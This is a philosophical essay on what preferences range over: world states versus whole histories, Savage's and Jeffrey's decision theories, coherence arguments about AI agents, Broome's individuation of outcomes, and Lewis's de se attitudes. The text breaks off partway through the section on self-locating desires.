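# Indexical preferences and the objects of preference in a deterministic universe

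## What a preference is and what it could range over

To prefer one thing to another is to rank two alternatives. Economists, decision theorists and moral philosophers all build on this relation, but they disagree about what the alternatives are. For example, a pianist, Anna, has begun a sonata and wants to play it to the end. She may want the world to be in a certain state at a certain moment, with her playing the last chord at nine o'clock. If that were all she wanted, she could skip the slow movement and lose nothing. She may instead want a course of events in which the notes follow one another from the first bar to the last, so that the final chord matters only as the end of that course. Or she may want *herself* to be the one who plays, which even the full course of events leaves out. A complete record of the evening might include a pianist called Anna who finishes the sonata, but if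 Anna had forgotten her own name, she could read that record and still not know whether she had got what she wanted.

The readings differ in what they treat as the object of a preference. A *world state* is everything that is true of the universe at one instant. A *history* is the whole sequence of world states. A *possible world* is a complete way reality could be, including its past and future, so each one contains a whole history.

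### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is an evaluation because it concerns value rather than fact, subjective because it belongs to an agent, and comparative because it compares one item with another, whereas words such as "good" and "desired" apply to a single item. In these terms, Anna's wish to finish is a preference for finishing over breaking off.

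A *preference relation* is one agent's ranking of alternatives, written "A is preferred to B". An agent who regards two alternatives as equally good is indifferent between them. The alternatives ranked form the relation's *domain of preference*. Decision theorists usually impose two conditions on the ranking. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two members of the domain. Transitivity requires that an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. Philosophers have disputed both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) argues against completeness on the grounds that it is doubtful a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

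A *utility function* represents a preference relation by assigning numbers to alternatives, with higher numbers for preferred ones. For a finite domain, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive, and any numbers in the right order will do. Measuring how much better one alternative is than another also requires preferences among lotteries. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best for a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok must then get 3/4 if Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, or 4 if Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5. Both assignments represent the same preferences because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

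Utility in this sense is not pleasure or welfare. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a soldier knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades, and that death may well have the highest utility among her options.

This leaves open what belongs in the domain. Economists commonly use bundles of goods, but people want goods for what they can do with them. Whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a house, build one or make a sculpture. A person who wants tea would not be satisfied with a certificate of ownership for a cup of tea locked in a safe. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a case in which whether a person looks rational depends on the choice of domain. Emily cannot decide between a red mug and a blue one and buys the red one more or less at random. Soon afterwards she turns down an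 offer of £1 to swap it for the blue one. If the domain contains only mugs, her conduct is incoherent, since someone indifferent between the mugs should have taken the pound. If it distinguishes never having had the red mug from giving it up, she is consistent, because she cares about changes to her possessions as well as what she ends up owning.

Most philosophers therefore take the objects of preference to be propositions. A *proposition* is something that can be true or false, and it is usually modelled as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The proposition that Anna finishes her sonata, for example, is the set of all worlds in which she finishes it. These countless worlds differ in details such as tomorrow's weather and the number of stars. Treating them as one alternative, because they differ only in ways one ignores, is called *coarse-graining*. It is harmless where the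 agent does not care about the differences. Someone whose only basic desire is to be free from pain, and for whom this is all or nothing, divides the possible worlds into two classes and is indifferent among the worlds within each. So an agent can have preferences over complete worlds without having opinions about every detail of them.

### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

Two frameworks for choice under uncertainty differ in what they take preferences to range over. The statistician Leonard Savage published his in 1954 in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972), which separates states, acts and consequences (many later writers call consequences outcomes). A state describes every relevant aspect of the world. A consequence is "anything that may happen to the person". An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook with five good eggs already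 in a bowl must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | five-egg omelette |

If the agent's ranking of the acts satisfies Savage's axioms, there are a probability function over states and a utility function over consequences such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique except for its zero and unit. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its consequences in the different states, weighted by the probabilities of those states.

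Savage's "state" is different from a world state. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, note that his states correspond to the possible worlds of other systems. His examples of what "the world" could be range from a single egg to the entire past, present and future of the universe. He thought choosing the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, but he found the largest one vague and preferred small worlds suited to the problem. A state of a small world is then a set of states of a larger one. "The brown egg is rotten" fully describes a state of a world containing only that egg, and it covers 2,048 states of a world containing that egg and eleven others.

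In this framework, the agent has beliefs about states and desires about consequences. Savage suggested that consequences might be called states of the person, in contrast to states of the world, so the framework has a first person built into it. A consequence may include the well-being of others, but it is always something that matters to the person choosing.

Separating states from consequences has a drawback. Savage's theorem requires a ranking of every possible way of attaching consequences to states, including constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu imagine a traveller who chooses to fly to a nearby city. "Arrived by plane" is one consequence of her choice, and the matching constant act would have her arrive by plane even in the state in which the airline has cancelled the flight. They prove that the theory needs only two constant acts, provided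 the agent is not indifferent between them and each act has only finitely many consequences. The problem gets worse as consequences become more detailed. If a consequence described a whole history, it would already include the state in which it occurs, and almost every act in Savage's domain would be a contradiction, so anyone who wants to rank complete histories has a reason to use a different theory.

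The philosopher Richard Jeffrey offered an alternative in 1965. In his theory propositions are the objects of belief and of desire alike, and an act is simply a proposition that the agent has the power to make true. "It rains tomorrow" and "Anna practises tomorrow" stand in the same ranking. Jeffrey's term for the utility of a proposition is desirability. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, gives "news value" as another name for it, which fits, since the quantity measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. For two propositions A and B that cannot both be true, Jeffrey's averaging formula is

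Des(A or B) = Des(A) × P(A | A or B) + Des(B) × P(B | A or B)

where P(A | A or B) is the probability of A on the supposition that one of the two is true.

Let A be the proposition that Anna plays the sonata through tonight, with desirability 10, and let B be the proposition that she starts it and breaks off, with desirability 4. She gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.1, so she will probably not play at all. "A or B" means that she sits down to play, which has a probability of 0.4. If she does, the probability that she finishes is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The desirability of sitting down to play is therefore 10 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.25 = 8.5. Using the unconditional probabilities as weights would give 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.1 = 3.4, which is less than the desirability of the worse alternative. This figure is so low only because Anna will probably not play, and being unlikely does not make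 something undesirable. With conditional weights, the desirability of "A or B" never falls outside the range between the desirabilities of A and B.

Desirability in this sense depends on belief. If Anna grows more confident that she will finish once she starts, sitting down to play becomes more desirable to her, even though she hasn't changed her mind about what is good. To factor out the effect of belief, Schwarz turns to maximally specific propositions. Each describes a single possible world, so its desirability is not an average over different ways it could be true. Ethan Bolker, the mathematician who proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, assumed instead that every proposition in the domain divides into finer ones. The theorem therefore works without propositions that describe single worlds, and one can use Jeffrey's framework without deciding whether anyone has preferences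 between complete histories.

Jeffrey's domain is poorer than Savage's in that the agent views her own acts as an outsider would, as facts about the world. A set of possible worlds contains many people, but nothing in it identifies one of them as "me".

### Laws, branches and points of view

*Determinism* is the thesis that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix every later state. If it is true, the state of the world at eight o'clock leaves only one way for Anna's evening to go, whether or not anyone could predict it.

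A *reversible law* is a deterministic law under which a world state also fixes every earlier state. Not every deterministic law is reversible. Under a rule that halves a whole number and rounds down, each number has one successor, but a 3 may have come from a 6 or a 7.

The *many-worlds interpretation* of quantum mechanics grew out of work that the physicist Hugh Everett published in 1957. Ordinary quantum theory gives a probability for each possible outcome of a measurement, and only one outcome occurs. On Everett's approach, every possible outcome occurs, and the universe divides into *branches*, which are nearly independent courses of events. A branch's *weight* is the squared size of its quantum amplitude, and it equals the branch's probability in ordinary quantum theory. One possible world contains all the branches, so they are not alternative possible worlds, despite the interpretation's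 name.

An *indexical* is a word or thought whose reference depends on who uses or thinks it, when and where. "I", "now" and "here" are the standard examples. If Anna and a pianist in the next room both think "I want to finish", the word "I" refers to a different person in each thought.

A *centred world* is a possible world with an individual and a time marked in it. Suppose Anna finishes at nine o'clock and the pianist next door gives up at the same moment. This one possible world corresponds to at least two centred worlds, one marking Anna, who has finished, and one marking her neighbour, who has not. An *indexical preference* ranks centred worlds, so it can distinguish two positions in the same possible world. The arguments for admitting such preferences mostly start from people who know a great deal about the world but don't know who they are in it or what time it is.

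### Attitudes and patterns of choice

A separate dispute concerns what sort of fact a preference is. On the mental account, it is a judgement that one alternative is better or more choiceworthy than another, and this judgement explains what the agent chooses. Most philosophers and decision theorists hold this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory. On the behavioural account, which the economist Paul Samuelson put forward in 1938, to prefer A to B is just to choose A, or to be disposed to choose it, when both are on offer. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer attributes to an agent based on what it chooses from a set of options.

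Savage leaned towards defining preference by choice. Loosely, he wrote, a person prefers one act to another if he would decide on it when he had to take one of the two. Savage thought it important that decisions rather than answers to introspective questions should determine preference, at least in principle. But he saw that the test fails when a person regards two acts as equivalent, because the person must still take one, and taking it doesn't show that he prefers it. Savage considered adding a tiny bonus to one act to see whether the person would then always take it, but conceded that the tester would already have to know what counts as a small bonus for that person.

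If preference is choice, an agent who must always choose something automatically has complete preferences, whereas if preference is judgement, she may leave some options unranked, and a forced choice may conceal this. The holder of a lottery ticket prefers winning to losing, although she never gets to choose between them. A mental account can attribute this preference to her directly, but a behavioural account has to construct it from other choices, actual or hypothetical. It would have to do the same for any preference between two complete histories of the universe.

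Jeffrey's theory has also attracted people who want something between these positions. The lecture notes *What Are Preferences?* follow him in treating subjective probabilities and preferences as theoretical constructs that can be derived together from patterns of action, and propose replacing the vaguer everyday notions of desire and belief with them. The theory's weakness is that, under the conditions of Bolker's theorem, the same preference ranking can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. This may be one reason economists have largely ignored the theory. The philosopher James Joyce is untroubled by this result because he thinks we should not expect reasonable conditions on a person's preferences to determine all her beliefs.

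These disputes leave three questions open. Do preferences rank world states, histories, or histories seen from someone's position in them? What can we infer about an agent's preferences from its choices if the laws of physics allow only one choice, or if every quantum outcome occurs? Is there one right way to express human desires in terms of physical reality, or do several fit the facts equally well?

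## World states or whole histories

Anna's wish to play her sonata from beginning to end seems to concern the history of the evening rather than its state at any one moment. Suppose she fell ill halfway through and regained consciousness in time to play the final bars, convinced she had played the rest. At nine o'clock she would be playing the last chord, as she had hoped, but she would not have got her wish.

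Writers on artificial intelligence came to this distinction through a dispute about what makes an agent's behaviour coherent. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that strong optimisation would remove any inconsistency that predictably left an agent worse off, so we should expect such an agent to look as if it maximises expected utility. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), objected that the axioms of expected utility theory constrain an agent's preferences at a single moment, among lotteries that it mostly never faces, whereas Yudkowsky's claim was about a series of observed choices. To apply the axioms to such a series, one has to decide what the agent is choosing between each time.

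### Ngo's two definitions

Under Ngo's first definition, the domain of preference consists of world states. Whenever the agent acts, it chooses between lotteries over states, and its behaviour is coherent if a single utility function u over states fits all of its choices. The agent may look ahead, so the total value V of being in a state s includes whatever the state leads to:

V(s) = u(s) + the expected V of the next state, given the best available action

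A coherent agent always takes the action with the highest expected value. The past matters to it only as evidence about the present and the future.

Under the second definition, the domain consists of histories, which Ngo calls world-trajectories. Each action is then a choice between lotteries over complete courses of the universe. Only one history ever occurs, although a new world state occurs at every moment, and the agent's later choices may depend in any way on earlier events. These definitions make it easy to see what each domain allows, although Ngo has since added a note to the post saying that he is no longer confident they are useful. He still stands by the post's general argument.

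A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, though she could have stayed put at any point. She is back where she started with $150 less. Under the first definition, with the three cities as the states, she is incoherent. However she values the cities, she paid $50 to leave one that she values at least as much as the others. Under the second definition she has done nothing wrong, since she may assign more utility to histories in which she travels in a circle, as people often do. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. He doesn't mind paying to end up where he began, because he wanted to be in Paris for a bit and then go home.

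The first definition excludes other preferences besides those for round trips. In an example of Ngo's, a writer wants her book to be so timeless that at least one person reads it in each of the next thousand years. There may be no single world state with enough information to determine whether she succeeded. By the last year, the record of whether anyone read the book in the four-hundredth year may be missing or falsified. Adding up the values of many states doesn't capture her preference either. If each moment when someone is reading the book adds to the total, a year with two readers can make up for a year with none, but she wants at least one reader every year. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave Ngo an example much like Anna's. A person wants to play a great song all the way through and would not be satisfied to play the final note while falsely believing that he had already played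 the rest.

Ngo thinks that much of ordinary morality works this way too. Deontologists, who judge acts by rules and duties as well as by results, care whether Anna kept her promise, which depends on what she promised last week. He concludes that it is more plausible to model humans as caring about histories than about states.

One can try to save the first definition by including the past in the description of each state. "Silence at ten o'clock" would then split into "silence at ten o'clock after a complete performance" and "silence at ten o'clock after half a performance". But this works only if something at ten o'clock still carries the information about what happened before, which depends on the laws of nature.

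### What deterministic laws do to the difference

Consider a universe with only three possible world states, A, B and C, and two deterministic laws that might govern it. Under the first, A leads to B, B to C, and C back to A. Under the second, all three lead to C. The table gives the first three moments of every possible history.

| First state | A → B, B → C, C → A | A → C, B → C, C → C |
|---|---|---|
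| A | A, B, C | A, C, C |
| B | B, C, A | B, C, C |
| C | C, A, B | C, C, C |

The first law is reversible. Suppose someone assigns utilities of 5, 2 and 0 to the three histories in the middle column, from top to bottom. At the third moment each history is in a different state, so she could just as well assign 5 to C, 2 to A and 0 to B at that moment. The same procedure works for any reversible law. Let U be a utility function over histories and let t be some particular time. Then define a utility function over states at t:

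u(s) = U(the history that is in state s at time t)

Under a reversible law, exactly one history is in state s at time t, so we can define u(s) as the utility U assigns to that history. Then u ranks the states at t just as U ranks the histories. Conversely, given a utility function over the states at t, we can assign each history the utility of its state at t. This requires no assumption about the laws, because every history has exactly one state at each time.

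C's value depends on the time, since C gets 5 at the third moment but belongs to the history with utility 2 at the second. Ngo's first definition gives each state one value regardless of time, so it doesn't fit a universe that keeps returning to the same three states. The difficulty disappears if no complete state recurs, either later in the same history or at a different time in another one. One can then assign the whole utility of each history to its state at t and zero to its other states, and the values along the history add up to its utility.

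The rewriting fails under the law in the right-hand column. Let A be a state in which Anna is playing music, B a state in which she is asleep, and C a silence that contains no trace of either. The histories that begin with A and B are both in C at every later moment. Someone may be glad that there was music, and so prefer the first history to the second. No utility function over later states can represent this preference, because it must give both histories the same number. A utility function over first states can, because under a deterministic law any two different histories have different first states. But a person who cares only about how things end up cannot have this preference.

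Ngo mentions the reversible case in a footnote. Quantum mechanics is unitary, meaning that the evolution of an isolated quantum system could in principle run backwards. If that holds for everything, then the present state of the multiverse, with all its branches, contains the information needed to work out whether anyone read the book in the four-hundredth year. Ngo sets this aside because he doesn't think our expectations about advanced AI should depend on such low-level features of physics, and because if the present state does determine the whole past, then preferences over states have all the same problems as preferences over histories.

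Another reason, unrelated to AI, is that nobody could use the information. After Anna's last chord fades, its energy remains as slight motions of the molecules in the air and the walls. Under a reversible law, those motions differ according to whether she played the slow movement, but no one could measure them all and calculate backwards. People just say that the room is silent. That description fits an enormous number of detailed states, some with a complete performance in their past and some without. At this level, the room behaves as it would under the irreversible toy law, with different evenings ending in the same silence. Coarse-graining therefore restores the difference between ranking states and ranking histories, even if the underlying law is reversible. Human plans and hopes are almost always coarse in this way.

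The equivalence also shows less about what anyone values than it might seem to. The detailed states of the universe in which the writer has succeeded at the end of her thousand years probably have nothing in common that one could express in terms of the particles' positions at that moment. To find them, one would have to trace each possible final state back and check whether somebody read the book in every year. A utility function over final states would reproduce the writer's ranking, but one could construct it only by first knowing how she ranks histories. It is more natural to conclude that she cares about the history, which the final state happens to determine under a reversible law.

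Detailed states also undermine the case against the traveller, because she never returns to quite the same state. When she gets back to San Francisco she is slightly older and perhaps sunburned, the sun has moved, and she remembers the journey. Ngo writes F for the state she leaves in and F′ for the state she returns in. A utility function over detailed states can rank F′ above F, even with $150 missing, and then her preferences don't form a loop. Every choice anyone makes is between states that nobody has faced before, so no series of choices can prove a person incoherent under the first definition either.

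In everyday life we ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later, Ngo would take that as evidence of incoherent preferences, although strictly the second ice cream comes with a memory of having refused the first. But memories sometimes matter. A driver who goes down a road, finds it blocked and turns back now knows that it is blocked. The axioms don't specify which differences an agent may care about. Ngo concludes that a claim about coherence has content only if we sort outcomes by the features that humans consider important. He would rather predict behaviour using Shah's looser and openly subjective notion of "goal-directedness" than formal coherence.

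### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Shah's own argument concerns histories, and it takes only a few lines. Watch an agent for as long as you like and write down what it does. Then define

U(h) = 1 if history h contains those actions, and U(h) = 0 if it does not

The agent's behaviour maximised U, because it brought about a history with utility 1 and no alternative could have had more. This holds even under uncertainty, since every history the agent could have expected from those actions also has utility 1. The ranking behind U has only two levels, so it is complete and transitive. If Anna stops playing the piano in the middle of a bar, walks round it twice and goes to bed, she has maximised the function that assigns 1 to the histories in which she does exactly that. Grace gives the example of a creature that lies twitching on the ground, which we can describe as wanting exactly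 those twitches.

Shah used the construction to argue that coherence alone doesn't make an agent goal-directed. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, restates the argument as saying that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't imply goal-directedness. Fernandez accepts this as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

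The construction applies even to a falling stone. If the stone's movements count as actions, it maximises some utility function over histories. Finding a utility function that fits what something did is therefore no evidence that it prefers anything. If preferences are over histories and observed behaviour is the only evidence for them, the word "preference" adds nothing to a record of what happened.

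Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. Coherence arguments, as she understands them, rule out some combinations of behaviour with the beliefs and preferences an agent actually has. An observer may be able to describe the twitching creature as wanting its twitches, but the creature is still incoherent if its internal mechanisms favour something else. If it can notice this and change, it has a reason to, and its behaviour will then change too. She therefore regards coherence as a pressure that makes some kinds of behaviour more likely without excluding any.

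One of her examples is a program that buys gym memberships for its user. It agrees to a membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes its user can't attend. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it values memberships, better memberships and money, and weighs them inconsistently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards.

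Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside, to illustrate that an inner conflict can be real without showing in behaviour. One couple are happy to sit and talk. The other couple are stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to settle their quarrel eventually and drive off.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Shah's construction makes incoherence impossible. But it depends on the mental account of preference, because it requires facts about what the agent wants beyond what it does. Grace acknowledges that it is not obvious what inside a creature corresponds to its preferences, and that where nothing does, coherence arguments may not apply. She also admits that the pressure can't be very strong, since humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.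 Nor does the pressure favour one domain over the other. She imagines an agent that will trade fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days. She says this agent is not incoherent and has no reason of its own to change. By the same reasoning, an agent that really loves round trips can go on making them.

Knowing what the agent *would* have done in other circumstances, as well as what it did, does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose we have a complete list of what the agent would do after every possible course of events. We can then assign utility 1 to each history in which it always acts according to the list and 0 to every other history, and the agent again maximises utility. Grace states the construction in this stronger form. Counterfactual behaviour is informative only when it shows how the agent would choose among the *same* outcomes offered in a different way.

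*Rational choice* bases its definition of rational choices on this idea. A person's choices are rational if and only if any outcome she might reach through a sequence of decisions is one she would also have chosen directly from all the possible outcomes of the sequence. To test the traveller, we can offer her a single choice at the outset between staying in San Francisco for nothing, ending up in San Jose for $50, in Berkeley for $100, or back in San Francisco for $150. Her step-by-step behaviour fails the test if she would never choose the last option, but passes if she would, perhaps because she enjoys the drive.

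So the definition excludes what it should, but only if ending up in San Francisco after one decision is the same outcome as ending up there after three. The two histories differ, and someone defending the traveller could insist that she values making up her mind as she goes along, so the test needs a rule for when two outcomes count as the same.

### Broome on when outcomes differ

The philosopher John Broome looked for such a rule in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs his argument, which uses the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice chooses staying at home over going to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. If there are three outcomes here, his preferences are circular and violate transitivity.

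Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, whereas turning down Rome is not cowardly. He therefore counts four outcomes, because staying at home when the alternative was Rome differs from staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. His ranking of the four is transitive, since he likes staying at home instead of visiting Rome best, then Rome, then mountaineering, and likes staying at home instead of mountaineering least.

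Sometimes this kind of redescription is clearly right. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a friend lets you choose between two desserts and will eat the other one. You take a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple, but when the choice is between the two apples, you politely take the small one. These preferences form a circle, but they aren't irrational, because taking the big apple and leaving your friend the small one is ruder than taking it and leaving her an orange. But if every redescription is acceptable, transitivity rules out nothing, since one can always remove a circle by splitting an outcome in two. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. Shah's construction is an extreme case, because it divides outcomes so finely that no agent ever faces the same one twice.

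Broome's solution is a *principle of individuation*, which counts two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If the fear of looking like a coward can't make it rational to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, the two ways count as one outcome, and Maurice's preferences are intransitive after all. Broome also considers a variant that allows the two outcomes to be different but requires a rational person to be indifferent between them unless some difference justifies a preference. If Maurice's fear doesn't justify one, his preferences are irrational under this rule too.

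This brings values into the description of the alternatives, which one might expect to be neutral. One can't list the outcomes without first deciding what it is rational to care about. Broome brings values in openly, and doing so is the point of his argument. He opposes moderate followers of Hume, who accept any preferences that are consistent with one another. He argues that this position is unstable because the demand for consistency is empty without a rule for telling outcomes apart, and any such rule will exclude some preferences taken on their own.

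The principle's answer depends on what one thinks is worth caring about. The exact rustling of the leaves doesn't justify a preference, so it can't distinguish F′ from F. A sunburn does justify one, though hardly one worth $150. Most people would agree that it is rational to want to have really played the whole song, not merely to believe one did. If so, two histories that end in the same state can be different outcomes, and the domain has to include histories. Under the irreversible toy law, whether the histories with and without music are one outcome or two depends on whether it can be rational to care about a past that has left no trace, a question we can't answer with physics.

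Others have tried to solve the emptiness problem without giving reason the power to forbid preferences. The philosopher James Dreier makes the answer depend on whether Maurice actually cares which alternative he is turning down. If he does, he should be able to say that he would rather stay at home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering. He could never face that choice, because when he chooses between home and mountaineering, the alternative to home is mountaineering, not Rome, but he can imagine it. If he hasn't noticed that his preferences are circular, or has noticed and doesn't care, he is irrational.

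Mamou finds this test unreliable. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing and Rome even more, but she gets homesick if she goes to Rome knowing she could have stayed at home. Her quirk concerns Rome, so she may well prefer mountaineering to any kind of staying at home. She fails Dreier's test, yet her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's.

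Mamou thinks decision theory assumes that the description of a problem includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can't claim that the list of three outcomes and the list of four are both complete in this sense. He is irrational if the list of three is complete, but not if the list of four is. Deciding which is complete requires a separate theory of how to represent decisions, which nobody has yet worked out. Jeffrey's framework doesn't avoid the problem. His averaging formula places the desirability of "Maurice stays at home" between those of staying at home with and without looking like a coward, but it doesn't determine whether Maurice was choosing "home" as such or one of the more specific propositions.

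Mamou protects the theory from Broome's charge by moving the difficulty to an earlier stage, where he concedes that a critic of Hume could attack again. Still, his approach changes the question. Broome needs to know what it is rational to care about, whereas Dreier and Mamou need to know what Maurice in fact cares about. Theirs seems the better question if the aim is to describe a person's preferences rather than judge them. But we can't answer it from Maurice's choices, because a man who fears looking like a coward and a man who is muddled could both make them.

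*What We Choose, What We Prefer*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, requires, among other things, that an account of the objects of preference keep the usual axioms of rational choice plausible but possible to violate. The axioms become implausible if we describe the desserts only as fruit, because the polite guest's choices would then be irrational. But nobody could violate them if we treated every occasion of choice as a new outcome.

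### Ranking states and moving between them

Part of the dispute about travellers and loops comes from an ambiguity in what it means to prefer one state to another. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *a confusion about preference orderings*, starts from diagrams in which an arrow from A to C means that an agent prefers C to A. The agent won't necessarily move only along the arrows, though readers tend to assume it will. Suppose an agent likes C best, then A, then B. It is in A and can reach C only through B. If it can plan at all, it will go to B, the state it likes least. Similarly, a pianist who prefers playing well to resting, and resting to practising scales, may spend the afternoon on scales.

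It is clearer to keep the ranking of states separate from the facts about which moves are possible. If arrows instead represented the moves the agent makes, the one between A and B would point towards B, but the agent's preferences would then depend on which routes were open. Each time it thought of a plan with several steps, we would have to say that it had begun to prefer each step to the one before. The formula for Ngo's first definition keeps the ranking and the possible moves separate. The function u measures how good a state is in itself, V also depends on what the agent can reach from that state, and the agent's choices follow V. An observer who inferred u from single moves would get the agent's preference between A and B backwards.

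The same confusion affects the best-known argument against cyclic preferences, the *money pump*. An agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay a dollar for each improvement, so a trader can lead it from A back to A and collect three dollars. nostalgebraist asks what is wrong with this. If A, B and C include everything the agent cares about, then on returning to A it has lost nothing that matters to it. If it does care about money, the money belongs in the description of the states. The agent begins in A with $10, moves to B with $9, to C with $8 and to A with $7, and it would rather be in A with $10 than in A with $7. But an agent that can plan will foresee this and refuse to make all three trades. The pump works only on an agent that looks just one step ahead, and such an agent would also fail to reach C by way of B in the harmless example, which has no cycle.

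He admits that it is unclear where the planner should stop instead. The planner prefers B with $9 to staying in A with $10, C with $8 to B with $9, and A with $7 to C with $8, but it also prefers A with $10, where it began, to A with $7. He suggests that the real objection to cyclic preferences may be that one can't define planning for an agent that has them, which would be a serious fault but a different one from losing money.

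A commenter on the post replied that the puzzle arises from treating states at a time as the objects of preference. If the agent ranks complete histories instead, then an agent that is happy to keep cycling forever just likes an unusual history, and it can be rational even if it pays for every cycle. In response, nostalgebraist wrote that nobody ever has to choose between two complete histories. He has no immediate preferences about them, and could work out which he preferred only by adding up his preferences about the events they contain. He also objected that if histories can be ranked in any way, arguments such as the money pump make no sense, because they depend on an agent making several decisions in a row based on lasting preferences.

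The commenter reasonably answered the first point by saying that coarse-graining handles the details nobody has an opinion about, and answered the second with an example. Someone likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap every Saturday and every Monday. No one is exploiting him, since he gets what he wants each time. But suppose that for next Monday he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. He holds a voucher for a red shirt that day, exchanges it for a yellow voucher, exchanges that for a green one, and then pays $1 to get the red one back. If he cares only about money and which shirt he wears on which day, he would have done better to refuse every trade.

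This man ranks sets of histories, yet he is still vulnerable to the money pump because the trades themselves make no difference to what he prefers. If he enjoyed trading vouchers for its own sake, he would be like the tourist in Paris. Histories can therefore be the objects of preference without making every choice rational, provided that the person ignores most differences between histories. But even a complete history leaves out whether it is Friday *now*, as came up in another exchange under the post.

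## Preferences about oneself and about the present moment

A complete history of the universe leaves out whether today is Friday and which of its people is you. Since the 1970s many philosophers have argued, first about belief and then about desire, that some of these attitudes concern one's own place in the world and cannot have sets of possible worlds as their objects.

### The shopper and the two gods

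The philosopher John Perry published the best-known example in 1979. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, hoping to find the shopper with the torn bag and tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap, but he never caught up with anyone. Then he realised that the torn bag was in his own trolley, and he stopped to deal with it. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, but he had lacked the belief he would have expressed as "I am making a mess". No name or description can replace the "I" here. If he had learned that John Perry was making the mess, he would still have walked on unless he also believed that he was John Perry.

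The shopper also lacked some ordinary information, such as the fact that the torn bag was in John Perry's trolley. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) removed this complication by imagining two gods who know exactly which possible world they inhabit, and so know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, perhaps because both see every part of their world equally well and can't tell where they are looking from. If one of them found out, he would learn something, but it wouldn't be a new proposition, since he already knew all the true ones.

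People are usually better placed than the gods to work out who they are. Lewis also discusses Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. Each book rules out some worlds he might be living in, but he can't learn from any book alone that he is Lingens. He also needs to know what he himself is seeing. If he comes to believe from the books that only one person in the world is seeing such things, and that this person is Lingens, in aisle five on the sixth floor, he can conclude that he is Lingens and that he is there. This inference combines facts about the world with a belief he already had about himself, and the gods have no such belief to start from.

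Lewis concluded that the objects of our attitudes are properties rather than propositions. He treats a property as the set of all possible beings that have it. Every proposition has a matching property, that of living in a world where the proposition is true, so properties can replace propositions without loss. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. But some properties match no proposition. Of the two gods, one lives on the tallest mountain and the other doesn't, although they share a world, so no set of worlds corresponds to the property of living there. Lewis calls ascribing a property to oneself *de se*, Latin for "about oneself", and calls attitudes towards propositions *de dicto*.

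### Wanting to be the one on the tallest mountain

Lewis argues mainly from belief, but he meant his account to cover desire too. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, states it for belief, desire, hope and fear. In his example, a man looks into a mirror without realising it is one, sees someone with an ink-stained collar, and thinks "His collar is stained". The man could also want the person he sees to change his shirt, without wanting to change his own.

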